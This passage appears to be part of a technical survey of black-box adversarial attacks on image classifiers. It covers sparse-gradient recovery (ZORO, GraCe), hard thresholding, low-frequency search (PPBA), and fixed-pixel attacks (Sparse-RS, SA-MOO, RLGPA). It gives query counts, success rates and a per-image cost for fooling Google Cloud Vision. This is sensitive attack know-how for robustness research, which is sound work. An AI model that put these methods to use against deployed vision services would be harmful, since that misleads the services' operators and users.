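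*SparseFool* (2018), which introduced a white-box attack designed to change few pixels, suggests otherwise. It found that training a network against ℓ∞ attacks only slightly increased the share of the image that had to change, to 2.44%. The results may differ because Duhme and colleagues' training included attacks close to ℓ1. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results also suggest that ℓ∞ training gives little protection against ℓ1 attacks. Their ℓ∞-trained network was 71.0% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks, but only 16.4% accurate when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1.

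### Sparsity across norms and attacks

Duhme and colleagues found that the Gini and Hoyer measures of sparsity peaked near p = 1.3. If the ℓ1 limit were the main cause of sparsity, perturbations should instead become steadily sparser as p falls from 2 to 1. The team attributes the peak mainly to a change of solver. They used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and, for larger values, Auto-Frank–Wolfe, an adaptive Frank–Wolfe attack that works only for p above 1.

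They compared the two solvers by running Auto-Frank–Wolfe at p = 1.01, where the limit is almost the same as ℓ1. Auto-Frank–Wolfe changed fewer pixels on most networks. The ranking by the other two measures is unclear because the paper describes ℓ1-APGD as the less sparse attack in one account of the graph and the more sparse in another. Either way, two equally effective attacks with nearly identical limits produced supports of different sizes, so the support found by one solver is not a fixed property of the classifier.

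As p approaches 1, a Frank–Wolfe step puts nearly all of the change on the steepest coordinate, which helps explain the low pixel counts. At p = 1.01, ignoring the limits on pixel values, a coordinate with half the steepest slope changes by less than 10⁻³⁰ times as much as the steepest one. A change that small is lost to rounding when added to a pixel.

### What this means for black-box attacks

On undefended networks, a black-box attacker can usually choose between sparse and more spread-out ℓ1 attacks. This makes the search easier, because the attacker does not have to find one particular small set of coordinates. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested how much the choice of coordinates matters by restricting white-box attacks to random subsets. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, success fell substantially only when the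 attack could change less than about 10% of the coordinates. Under an ℓ∞ limit, halving the number of available coordinates had about the same effect as halving the budget. Under a Euclidean limit, keeping only a quarter of the coordinates had the same effect as halving the budget.

They treat ℓ1 separately because this scaling rule does not carry over directly, but a linear loss suggests that restricting the attack to a random subset of coordinates would weaken it even less. If the loss's slopes across the coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image were normally distributed, the steepest slope in a random tenth of the coordinates would typically be about 83% of the steepest slope overall. An attacker with a slightly larger budget could therefore ignore nine tenths of the image and still succeed by changing one coordinate.

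If spread-out ℓ1 attacks also work, an attacker has less reason to search for individual coordinates and can instead test changes to whole groups of pixels, as the ℓ1 Square Attack does.

The studies of Frank–Wolfe variants, capped attacks and ℓp norms all circulate as preprints, and all give the attacker exact gradients. They show what kinds of perturbation work but don't measure how many queries an attacker needs to find them.

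## Using sparse gradients to save queries

If only a few entries of the loss gradient are large, an attacker can find them with far fewer queries than measuring every coordinate would take. The technique comes from compressed sensing, and ZORO is the best-known black-box method that uses it. Against an ImageNet classifier, ZORO succeeded more often and changed fewer pixels than three methods that estimate gradients without assuming sparsity, but it used more queries. There is little evidence that classifiers' gradients are sparse enough for this technique. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker also gains little from finding the large entries, because the small ones contribute to the attack too.

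### A lower bound that grows with n

*Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) starts from a lower bound by Jamieson, Nowak and Recht. The bound covers convex losses whose gradients change smoothly, when every query returns the loss plus zero-mean random noise. In this setting, any derivative-free method needs on the order of n/τ² queries to guarantee a loss within τ of the minimum.

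An attack on a classifier differs from this setting because the loss is not convex and most networks return the same scores each time they receive the same image. But even without noise, the number of queries needed can grow with n. Suppose the loss is exactly linear with unknown slopes g, and the attacker has tested fewer than n perturbations. Some non-zero vector v is then perpendicular to all of them, so the slopes g + v would have produced the same loss values as g. The attacker needs n + 1 queries to determine g.

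Knowing that the gradient is sparse rules out most of these alternatives. If the attacker knows that at most s slopes are non-zero, g + v remains possible only if it also has at most s non-zero entries. With enough well-chosen tests, still far fewer than n, no such alternative remains.

### Measuring many slopes at once

Raising one coordinate by a small step h and dividing the change in the loss by h gives one slope. If the attacker instead moves every coordinate by h, up or down according to a vector z of random signs, the same calculation gives approximately

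z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + … + zₙgₙ.

This is a linear measurement of the gradient, meaning a weighted sum of all the slopes with known weights. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse vector from a small number of such sums.

Take a loss with eight coordinates, of which only the sixth has a non-zero slope, −3. The attacker doesn't know which coordinate matters and tests four sign vectors:

| Signs for coordinates 1 to 8 | Measured sum |
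|---|---|
| + + + + + + + + | −3 |
| + + + + − − − − | 3 |
| + + − − + + − − | −3 |
| + − + − + − + − | 3 |

The first sum equals the slope. The other three have the opposite, the same and the opposite sign to the first, and only the sixth column has the signs −, +, − in its last three rows. The attacker has therefore found the coordinate and its slope with five queries, including one at the starting point, while forward differences would take nine.

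When more slopes are non-zero, their columns add together and the attacker needs more directions to separate them. Random signs work with high probability if the number of directions is a constant times s log(n/s). For a CIFAR-10 image with n = 3,072 and s = 60, s log(n/s) is about 236, while a full forward-difference gradient takes 3,073 queries. The actual saving depends on the constant.

Recovery does not require any of the gradient's entries to be exactly zero. Cai and colleagues call a gradient compressible if its i-th largest entry, by absolute value, shrinks at least as fast as 1/i raised to some power greater than 1. The few largest entries then account for nearly all of the gradient's length, and recovery approximates them well.

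### ZORO

ZORO draws m random sign vectors at the start and reuses them throughout. Each iteration then does the following:

1. Query the current point x and the m points x + hzᵢ, and compute the m measurements.
2. Find a gradient with at most s non-zero entries that fits the measurements closely.
3. Take a step against this gradient.
4. Adjust the result with a proximal step, which applies a constraint or penalty that the attacker already knows.

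Only the first step uses queries. For the second, ZORO uses CoSaMP, a recovery algorithm by Needell and Tropp. CoSaMP keeps a list of candidate coordinates. In each round, it subtracts the measurements its current slopes predict from the actual ones, picks the 2s coordinates whose signs best match the remainder, and adds them to the list. It then fits slopes to all the listed coordinates by least squares and keeps the s largest.

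The proximal step finds the point y that minimises ½‖x − y‖₂² + αr(y), where x is the point after the gradient step, α is the step size and r is the penalty. If r is zero inside an allowed set and infinite outside it, the step projects x onto that set. If r is λ times the number of changed coordinates, the step resets every change smaller than √(2αλ) to zero and keeps the rest.

#### Choosing s as the attack proceeds

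The attacker doesn't know s, and Cai and colleagues observed that gradients become less compressible near a solution. Their adaptive version, AdaZORO, first makes s measurements and fits them using only the coordinates from the previous gradient estimate. If the fit is poor, it makes the remaining measurements and runs CoSaMP. If that fit is also poor, it raises s, adds new measurements to the existing ones and tries again.

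As written, the first check can pass even if the coordinates are wrong, because s unknown slopes can nearly always be chosen to fit s measurements perfectly. A few extra measurements would make the check meaningful.

In a portfolio problem with 225 variables, AdaZORO needed half as many queries as a random-direction method and a fifth as many as forward differences. Its gradient estimates had 40 to 72 non-zero entries, up to a third of the total, so this approach can save queries even when the gradient is not very sparse.

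#### The convergence theorem

For a convex loss with compressible gradients, Cai and colleagues prove that ZORO comes within τ of the minimum, with high probability, after a number of queries on the order of s log(n)/τ. They assume that:

- the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved;
- the sizes of all n² second derivatives add up to at most H;
- the error in each query is at most σ;
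- the loss and its gradient both grow without limit far from the solutions;
- s is large enough for the slopes outside the top s to cause little error.

If the loss also curves upwards strongly enough away from its minimisers, the factor 1/τ improves to log(1/τ).

This does not contradict the lower bound of n/τ², because the theorem assumes query errors that are bounded in size rather than errors that average to zero, and it holds only when τ is above a minimum set by σ and H. For non-convex losses, a separate theorem bounds the number of queries needed to reach a point where the gradient is small, but it requires exactly sparse gradients.

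The constants are also a problem. The proof needs the measurements to preserve the squared length of every vector with up to 4s non-zero entries to within about 38%, so that two different sparse gradients never produce nearly the same measurements. For s = 60, this includes vectors with 240 non-zero entries. 236 measurements cannot satisfy the condition, because some of these vectors would give a measurement of zero in every direction. By a standard estimate for random matrices, preserving lengths this well on even one typical set of 240 coordinates takes about 7,700 measurements, more than twice as many as a full gradient needs.

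Cai and colleagues say that a constant of about 1 is usually appropriate in practice. CoSaMP can succeed without the theorem's guarantee, but the reduction from 3,073 queries to about 236 is then an empirical claim.

#### The ImageNet attack

Cai and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 100 correctly classified ImageNet images, minimising the attack loss plus λ times the number of changed coordinates. They treated each image as having 65,536 variables. At every iteration ZORO chose 2,000 of them at random and recovered s = 10 slopes from m = 50 measurements. The competing methods used 10 queries per iteration. Multiplying queries per iteration by the average number of iterations before the first success gives the last column:

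| Method | Success rate | Pixels changed | Euclidean length | Iterations | Approximate queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SCD | 78% | 0.89% | 57.5 | 240 | 2,400 |
| ZO-SGD | 78% | 100% | 37.9 | 159 | 1,590 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 81% | 100% | 28.2 | 172 | 1,720 |
| ZORO | 90% | 0.73% | 21.1 | 59 | 3,010 |

ZO-SCD measures single coordinates, while ZO-SGD and ZO-AdaMM use random directions. Cai and colleagues describe ZORO's query count as slightly worse than the others, but by this calculation it is 25% to 89% higher. Part of the difference arises because ZORO succeeds on harder images. Counting each failure as the full limit of about 10,000 queries gives averages of about 3,700 for ZORO and 3,300 for ZO-AdaMM.

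The small number of changed pixels doesn't show that the gradients were sparse. ZORO changes at most ten coordinates per iteration, so a run that succeeds after 59 iterations can change at most 590, or 0.9% of 65,536, regardless of the loss function. The distortion figures also need caution, because ZO-SCD's length of 57.5 is too large for the number of pixels it changed unless some coordinates moved by more than their full range.

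ZORO's changes were few but large, and they looked like speckle noise. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, restored the correct label on 92% of the successful attacks at its best setting. The same filter caused errors on 7% of the original images.

### Choosing each measurement from the last

ZORO fixes its measurements in advance, while GraCe, the method introduced in *Gradient Compressed Sensing* (Qiu and Tong, 2024), uses the result of each query to choose the next one. GraCe needs on the order of s log log(n/s) queries per step.

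In the eight-coordinate example, the attacker could raise every coordinate by h, then raise each coordinate i by i times h. The two measured sums are −3 and −18. Their ratio, 6, is the number of the coordinate that matters. This takes three queries instead of five.

The trick fails when other slopes interfere. If coordinate 2 has a slope of 0.6, the sums become −2.4 and −16.8, and the ratio is 7 instead of 6. GraCe avoids this by starting with coarser labels. Suppose coordinates 1 to 4 share the label 1 and coordinates 5 to 8 share the label 2. The sums are then −2.4 and −5.4, and the ratio, 2.25, rounds to 2, the correct label. The attacker discards the first four coordinates, which removes the interference from coordinate 2. Two more queries, with a separate label for each remaining coordinate, identify coordinate 6.

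GraCe first divides the image into random groups, so that most contain at most one large slope. It then runs this search in each group, assigning random signs to stop the small slopes from adding up. As it discards coordinates, the large slope stands out more, and the method can use many more labels in the next round. With 20 labels in the first round, the recommended rule gives 89 in the second and 839 in the third. This rapid growth produces the double logarithm. Finally, GraCe measures the slope of each coordinate it has found with one ordinary finite difference.

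A smaller growth rate doesn't guarantee fewer queries at realistic sizes. With the group size that Qiu and Tong used in their experiments and 20 labels in the first round, the counts for s = 60 are:

| Coordinates | Forward differences | s log(n/s) | GraCe, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 3,073 | 236 | 441 |
| 268,203 (Inception-v3) | 268,204 | 504 | 603 |

The third column sets ZORO's constant to 1, which favours ZORO. Even so, the improvement from log to log log is not visible at these image sizes.

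The theory also assumes a very uneven gradient. The proof that GraCe reliably finds a large slope requires that slope to be about 135 times the Euclidean norm of the other slopes in its group. This is still a strict condition, though the figure was about 579,000 for the algorithm GraCe adapts. Qiu and Tong's general assumption, which they describe as weaker than compressibility, is that the s largest slopes account for at least a fraction ρ of the gradient's squared norm. Every gradient satisfies this with ρ = s/n, so the assumption is restrictive only when ρ is much larger. Their convergence bound grows with 1/ρ².

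GraCe did best on all three test problems. Two were artificial functions with 10,000 variables. The third, with 13,225 variables, was an attack on a graph, in which the attacker changes the links among 115 vertices to make two of them less connected. With equal numbers of queries on the graph problem, GraCe reduced the objective to 32.4% of its starting value. An older sparse method based on LASSO, a regression technique that favours few non-zero coefficients, reached 33.8%, and plain random search reached 41.3%. ZORO, another sparse-recovery method, made almost no progress, finishing at 99.998%.

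Qiu and Tong say it is still unknown whether s log log(n/s) is the best possible rate for sparse gradients. Their tests did not include any image classifiers.

### Keeping only the largest changes

Zeroth-order hard thresholding requires the perturbation, rather than the gradient, to be sparse. After each step along an estimated gradient, it keeps the k entries of the perturbation that are largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, (0.3, −0.05, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.3, 0, 0.2, 0). The perturbation therefore changes at most k coordinates of the input, even if every entry of the gradient is non-zero.

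Thresholding can move the attack away from the solution. Suppose k = 1, the best perturbation is (0.6, 0), and the current one is (0.4, 0.5), which is 0.54 away. Thresholding keeps the wrong entry and gives (0, 0.5), which is 0.78 away. Noise in the gradient estimate makes such mistakes more likely.

SZOHT, the first method of this kind, therefore needs accurate gradient estimates for its convergence guarantee. *New Insight of Variance Reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* (Yuan, de Vazelhes and colleagues, 2024) gives the conditions. If each test direction changes one coordinate, the target solution has ten non-zero entries out of 3,072, and the loss is as well-behaved as possible, the guarantee requires about 1,400 directions per step. The number of entries SZOHT keeps, k, must also be at least 72 times the number of non-zero entries in the target solution.

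Yuan and colleagues relax the first condition by reusing earlier gradient estimates. Their method applies when the loss is an average over several images, as in a universal attack, where one perturbation must fool the model on all of them. In one version, VR-SZHT, the attacker estimates the gradient for every image at a reference point and averages the results. At each later step, the attacker picks one image at random and estimates its gradient at both the current point and the reference point. The attacker subtracts the reference estimate from the current one, adds the average, and uses the result for the step. When the points are close, most of the variation between images cancels. The noise from the random test directions cancels only if both estimates use the same directions.

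The method provably no longer needs a minimum number of directions to converge, although using more still speeds up convergence. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex when restricted to sparse vectors, which may not hold for a classifier's loss. The method helps much less in an attack on a single image, because there is no variation between images to remove.

Their experiment used ten CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, with k = 60 and a limit of 600 evaluations. Each evaluation tested one image, so the limit was far below the number needed for one forward-difference gradient. Yuan and colleagues report that their best version, SARAH-SZHT, fooled the network on seven of the ten images, although the labels printed under the images show six. By the same labels, plain SZOHT fooled it on five and the other two variance-reduced versions on four each. One of those two, SAGA-SZHT, reached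 the lowest average loss despite fooling the network on fewer images than SZOHT or SARAH-SZHT. All five methods succeeded on the same three images, and differences of one or two images out of ten are too small to rank them.

### Searching only low frequencies

A perturbation that changes every pixel can still be sparse in another representation of the image. The discrete cosine transform writes an image as a sum of cosine waves, from slow changes across the whole image to fine detail. Earlier studies had found that adversarial perturbations tend to lie in the low frequencies. Li, Ji and colleagues used this finding to build an attack called PPBA in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020). PPBA searches over the amplitudes of 1,500 to 4,000 low-frequency waves and leaves the rest at zero. For a 224-by-224 colour image, this reduces the number of variables from 150,528 to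 as few as 1,500.

At each step, PPBA raises each amplitude by 0.01, lowers it by 0.01 or leaves it alone. It tests the combined change with one query and keeps it if the loss falls. For each amplitude, it also records how often each choice has been part of a successful step. If raising an amplitude has succeeded 60% of the times it was tried, leaving it alone 40% and lowering it 20%, PPBA next makes these choices with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

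Li and colleagues present PPBA as compressed sensing, but it has no sparse vector to recover. It fixes in advance which frequencies may be non-zero, whereas ZORO and GraCe use queries to find which coordinates matter. PPBA's query savings depend on choosing the right frequencies. When Li and colleagues restricted the NES attack on ResNet-50 to low frequencies, its success rate rose from 52.0% to 79.2%. Restricting it with a random projection lowered the rate slightly, to 50.7%, so reducing the number of variables was not enough to help.

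These are some of their results for 1,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 2,000 queries. The query counts are means over successful attacks:

| Limit and network | NES | Bandits | SimBA-DCT | PPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length 5, ResNet-50 | 52.0%, 1,078 | 74.7%, 621 | 87.0%, 604 | 84.8%, 430 |
| ℓ∞ size 0.05, ResNet-50 | 68.7%, 867 | 84.9%, 409 | 88.4%, 646 | 96.6%, 427 |
| ℓ∞ size 0.05, Inception-v3 | 51.2%, 848 | 59.9%, 592 | 64.2%, 747 | 67.9%, 566 |

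SimBA-DCT also uses cosine waves, but adds or subtracts one at a time. PPBA usually succeeded more often than the older attacks. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, it removed the original top three labels for 84% of 50 images with ε = 16/255, using 314 queries on average. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Li and colleagues quote, that is about 47 cents per image.

The Square Attack, which does not use frequencies, appears to do better still. It averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3 at the same ε, which implies that it fooled at least 89% of its images within 2,000 queries. PPBA fooled 67.9% within that limit, though on a different sample.

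PPBA's perturbations are not sparse in pixels, because a single low-frequency wave changes almost the whole image. These results therefore don't show whether the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels.

### How quickly the slopes shrink

How well ZORO and GraCe work depends mainly on how fast the sorted slopes of a real attack loss decline. Cai and colleagues plotted these slopes for an ImageNet attack at 100 random points and concluded that the gradients were highly compressible. Each plot covered a random 1,000-dimensional part of the input. If this means 1,000 random coordinates, ten large slopes among them would suggest about 655 among all 65,536. The points were also random rather than taken from the path of an attack, and Cai and colleagues found that gradients became less compressible along that path.

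Sorted values always decline, so the shape of the curve matters. The next table shows what different rates of decline would imply for 3,072 slopes. The second column is the 60 largest slopes' share of the gradient's squared length, and the third is their share of the sum of the slopes' absolute values. The last column is the smallest s that satisfies ZORO's theorem, using the paper's approximate constants.

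| Size of the ith largest slope | Share of squared length | Share of total size | s required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i² | over 99.99% | 99% | about 15 |
| 1/i^1.5 | 99.99% | 91% | about 93 |
| 1/i^1.25 | 99.9% | 78% | about 900 |
| 1/i | 99% | 54% | not covered |
| Normally distributed | 14% | 6.5% | not covered |

A modest difference in the rate of decline changes the required s by a factor of 60. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, who designed SignHunter, assumed that network gradients are not sparse. A plot of one attack loss does not show whether gradients are sparse in other networks, especially adversarially trained ones.

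### Whether the large slopes stay in place

If the same coordinates matter throughout an attack, the attacker can find them once and then measure only those. Qiu and Tong observed that the best candidates were typically the same, or at least highly correlated, from one step to the next. GraCe starts from scratch at every step, while AdaZORO tries the previous coordinates first.

Overlooking this distinction has led to an error in the theory. Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Balasubramanian and Ghadimi that ordinary random-direction descent benefits from sparse gradients automatically, so that its query count grows only with a power of log n. Cai and colleagues found that the proof works only if the same s coordinates matter at every point. Random-direction estimates approximate the gradient of the loss averaged over nearby points. If different coordinates matter at different points, this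 average depends on all of them, and Cai and colleagues prove that its gradient has more than s non-zero entries everywhere.

ZORO's theorem allows the large slopes to shift to different coordinates, but the attacker must use queries to recover them again at each step. Even if the slopes never changed, the useful coordinates would, because a coordinate that reaches black or white can't be pushed any further in that direction.

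### Noise and rounding

Small errors in the scores limit how accurately any of these methods can estimate a gradient. In ZORO, a larger step h increases the error from the curvature H, while a smaller one magnifies the query error σ. The best choice is h = 2√(σ/H), which leaves an error of up to about 20√(σH) in the gradient estimate. Reducing σ by a factor of 100 lowers this bound by only a factor of ten.

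H can be large even when the loss looks nearly flat. A CIFAR-10 image has about 9.4 million second derivatives, and if their average size were 0.00001, H would be about 94. With σ = 0.000001, the floor would then be about 0.19, enough to hide many small slopes. Cai and colleagues found that second derivatives also decline quickly when sorted, which would limit H, but they measured this in the same 1,000-dimensional samples.

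Rounding is worse for a loss based on logarithms. If a service reports two decimals, a reported score of 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so its logarithm could be wrong by almost 0.7. Two nearby images may also receive identical scores, which makes the measurement zero. GraCe is particularly sensitive to these errors because it rounds the ratio of two small differences to find a label. Qiu and Tong list the need for noise-free queries as a limitation.

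### From a sparse gradient to an attack

Under an ℓ1 limit, the best linear step needs only the steepest coordinates, which are the ones sparse recovery finds. Sparse recovery still depends on the gradient being compressible. If the 3,072 slopes were normally distributed, the steepest would be about 3.6 times the typical size, but their Euclidean norm would be about 55 times that size. Each random-sign measurement combines all the slopes, so identifying even the steepest coordinate would take a number of queries comparable to n. Even if each gradient is sparse, the full perturbation may not be, because the steepest coordinate can change from step to step.

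Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best linear step uses the sign of every slope. The third column of the table above shows the share of the possible reduction an attacker gets by moving only the 60 steepest coordinates. When slopes shrink like 1/i, these coordinates account for 99% of the gradient's squared length but only 54% of the possible reduction. With normally distributed slopes, they account for 6.5% of the possible reduction.

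The attacker could instead skip sparse recovery, average the same 236 random-sign measurements, as NES does, and move every coordinate according to the estimated sign of its slope. If the slopes were normally distributed and the loss were linear, this noisy estimate would achieve about 27% of the possible reduction in loss, four times as much as moving only the 60 steepest coordinates could.

Recovery has little advantage over the simple average here, even when the gradient is truly sparse. If 60 slopes are equal in size and the rest are zero, the simple average gets about 98% of the 60 signs right and achieves about 95% of the possible reduction. It also moves the other 3,012 coordinates in arbitrary directions, but this has no effect when the loss is linear. Under an ℓ∞ limit, a sparse gradient can therefore save queries without the attacker identifying the coordinates that matter. Identifying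 them becomes worthwhile when the attack may change only a few pixels.

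## Attacks that fix the number of changed pixels

An ℓ0 attack can change at most k pixels, but can give each any colour. The best-known black-box attack of this kind, Sparse-RS, fooled an ImageNet network on every image tested by changing 150 of the 50,176 pixels, with a median of 25 queries. With a limit of 50 pixels, the median rose to 88. Lowering k leaves far fewer sets of pixels to choose from, but a smaller fraction of them fool the network, so the search takes longer.

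### Choosing the pixels and their colours

The attacker has to solve

minimise f(x₀ + δ) subject to at most k changed pixels and x₀ + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

This means choosing both a set of pixels and their new values. The number of possible sets grows very quickly with k, even for a 28-by-28 grey image. The times below assume ten milliseconds per query and only one new value per pixel:

| k | Possible sets | Time to test them all |
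|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 8 seconds |
| 2 | 306,936 | 51 minutes |
| 3 | 80 million | 9 days |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 770 years |
| 10 | 2 × 10²² | 7 trillion years |

In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) note that finding the smallest successful perturbation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Testing pixels one at a time also takes many queries. CornerSearch, an earlier black-box attack, begins by trying eight colours at every pixel, which takes 401,408 queries on a 224-by-224 image.

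### Where ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks differ

Because the ℓ0 limit is not convex, attackers often limit the ℓ1 norm instead. An ℓ1 budget of k allows every valid perturbation that changes at most k coordinates. If every coordinate could move by up to 1 in either direction, the ℓ1 ball of radius k, with each change capped at 1, would be the smallest convex set containing all these perturbations. This is why ℓ1 is called the convex relaxation of ℓ0. Under the same assumption, a linear loss would have the same minimum over this convex set as over the sparse perturbations.

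In a real image, some coordinates have less room to move than others. Take the earlier four-coordinate example, with x₀ = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6) and slopes of −3, 2, 0 and 0.5. With a budget of 0.4, the best ℓ1 attack was (0.1, −0.3, 0, 0). An ℓ0 attack with k = 1 multiplies the size of each slope by the room available, which gives possible reductions of 0.3, 1, 0 and 0.3. It therefore lowers the second coordinate to zero and leaves the first unchanged, even though the first has the steepest slope.

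A curved loss can make the two problems differ more, because an ℓ1 attack can often spread its changes over many coordinates and still succeed. Cinà and colleagues compared two white-box attacks: EAD, which is an ℓ1 attack, and σ-zero, which minimises a smooth version of the ℓ0 count. This version counts a change of δᵢ in a coordinate as δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + 0.001), so a change of 0.5 counts almost fully and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. On a defended CIFAR-10 network, EAD changed a median of 90 coordinates and σ-zero changed 11. On a network trained against ℓ1 attacks, the medians were 800 and 32.

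### Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS applies the random search of the Square Attack to sets of pixels. It starts by choosing k pixels at random and setting each colour channel of each pixel to 0 or 1, so every changed pixel has one of eight extreme colours. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random share of the changed pixels and restore their original colours.
2. Choose the same number of unchanged pixels and give them random extreme colours.
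3. Query the classifier, and keep the swap only if the loss has fallen.

The attack stops when the classifier returns a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the target label. Pixels that stay in the set keep their colours, so the attack can correct a badly coloured pixel only by removing it and perhaps selecting it again later.

The share of pixels that Sparse-RS swaps per step shrinks on a fixed schedule. In untargeted ImageNet attacks with k = 150 and a limit of 10,000 queries, it swaps about 22 pixels per step at first, 11 after 50 steps and two after 8,000. With k = 50, the number falls from seven or eight pixels to one.

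These are the results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries:

| Network | k | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16-BN | 50 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| VGG-16-BN | 150 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 150 | 100% | 359 | 49 |

The best competing attack under the same limit ran PGD₀, a version of projected gradient descent that keeps only k changed pixels, on estimated gradients. With k = 50, it succeeded on 49.1% of images for VGG-16-BN and 38.0% for ResNet-50. Targeted Sparse-RS attacks with k = 150 succeeded on 98.2% and 95.6%, but their median query counts were 4,914 and 6,960.

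Croce and colleagues explain the low query counts by analysing a linear classifier with yes-or-no inputs, where the attack swaps one input at a time. If the attack succeeds with any k of the m most useful inputs, the expected number of queries is less than

(n − k) k (ln k + 2)/(m − k).

For 150,528 inputs and k = 50, random swapping takes about 30,600 queries if any 50 of the best 1% of inputs are enough, which is about a fifth of the queries needed for a forward-difference gradient. If the attack requires exactly the best 50, however, random swapping takes far more queries than measuring every input.

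### The comparison with white-box attacks

When Sparse-RS appeared, it also outperformed the white-box attacks that Croce and colleagues tested in untargeted attacks. The table gives robust errors, so a higher figure means a stronger attack:

| Network | Limit | Best white-box attack | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16-BN | 50 pixels | 87.0% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 pixels | 81.2% | 95.8% |
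| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 coordinates | 87.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 24 pixels | 68.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 24 coordinates | 28.2% | 38.3% |

Sparse-RS's lead was much smaller when the limit applied to coordinates instead of pixels, and it disappeared in some targeted attacks. With a limit of 150 coordinates on ResNet-50, the white-box attack PDPGD succeeded on 94.2% of images, compared with 80.0% for Sparse-RS.

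White-box attacks have since improved. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares Sparse-RS with Sparse-PGD, a newer white-box attack, in 18 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. After 10,000 steps each, Sparse-RS was stronger than the better of two Sparse-PGD versions in ten settings and weaker in eight. A Sparse-PGD step takes about three times as much computation, because it also computes a gradient. The original result therefore shows that the white-box ℓ0 attacks of the time were weak, not that gradients are useless for this problem.

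### Reducing the number of pixels during the attack

Sparse-RS always changes k pixels, even if fewer would do. *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) introduces SA-MOO, which searches for a perturbation that is both successful and small. SA-MOO allows each colour channel to change by −1, 0 or 1 before clipping to the valid range. The squared Euclidean length of such a perturbation equals the number of changed coordinates, so shortening the perturbation also makes it sparser.

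SA-MOO keeps two candidate perturbations and creates new ones by mixing their pixels and making random swaps like those in Sparse-RS. It compares candidates by three rules:

- A successful perturbation beats an unsuccessful one.
- Between two unsuccessful perturbations, the one with the lower loss wins.
- Between two successful perturbations, the shorter one wins.

Removing the mixing step left performance unchanged. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, with a starting limit of 150 pixels, SA-MOO succeeded on 97.6% of images and changed 130.6 pixels on average. A version of Sparse-RS that Williams and Li adapted to use the same three rules succeeded on 96.9% and changed 134.4 pixels. The gap was larger on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where SA-MOO changed 15.0 pixels and the adapted Sparse-RS changed 21.1, with success rates of 84.4% and 83.5%.

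Every SA-MOO run uses all of its allowed queries (1,000 on CIFAR-10 or 5,000 on ImageNet) because it keeps shrinking the perturbation after the label changes. These figures therefore don't show whether SA-MOO first succeeds in fewer queries than Sparse-RS. BruSLeAttack, a score-based method from 2024, uses Bayesian search to learn which pixels to replace.

### Restoring pixels when only the label is visible

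Label-only sparse attacks have no scores to show whether a swap has helped, so they start from an image that the classifier already labels as the attacker wants, such as a photograph of the target class. They then restore its coordinates to their values in the original image. The attacker keeps each restoration that leaves the label unchanged and undoes any that changes it.

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores coordinates in groups, each normally 0.2% of the coordinates that still differ from the original. A group therefore contains about 300 coordinates when every coordinate in an ImageNet photograph differs, and only one when 500 or fewer differ. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning during the attacks, chooses whether to halve or double this size. It also chooses whether to test first the groups with the smallest changes, those with the largest, or those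 whose coordinates were part of earlier successful restorations.

The table converts the median results into numbers of changed coordinates and compares them with SparseEvo, which evolves a list of the changes to keep:

| Attack | Query limit | RLGPA | SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 8 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 267 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 26 | 56 |
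| ImageNet ResNet-50, untargeted | 5,000 | about 60 | about 350 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | 20,000 | about 510 | about 1,050 |

RLGPA does best when it has enough queries to finish removing changes. With 1,000 queries on targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, SparseEvo is well ahead.

In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, learning to choose the group size was not significantly better than using a fixed size or choosing at random. Regrouping the coordinates after each round mattered much more, since keeping the original groups raised the median number of changes from 24.5 to 128. The network also relies on what it learned from earlier images. When Zhou and colleagues reset it before each attack, the median rose to 122.5. The query count for one image therefore leaves out the queries on earlier images that helped train the network.

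### Using gradients to propose changes

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* presents GRS, an attack that combines random search with gradients. GRS uses the gradient to choose candidate pixel swaps, but keeps a swap only if the measured loss falls. Although GRS is a white-box attack, it helps explain why Sparse-RS works well without gradients.

#### Why gradients mislead over a full pixel change

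A gradient describes small changes, while an ℓ0 attack may turn a pixel from black to white. Let g be the slopes of the margin in the pixel's C colour channels, and v the change to those channels. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by g · v. The paper's lemma bounds the difference between this prediction and the true change, Δm:

|Δm − g · v| ≤ λC/2,

where λ limits how fast the slopes change as the pixel moves. The proof adds up the slope along the path from the old colour to the new one. The slope can drift by at most λ times the distance moved, so the total error is at most λ/2 times the squared length of v. Each channel changes by at most 1, so the squared length is at most C.

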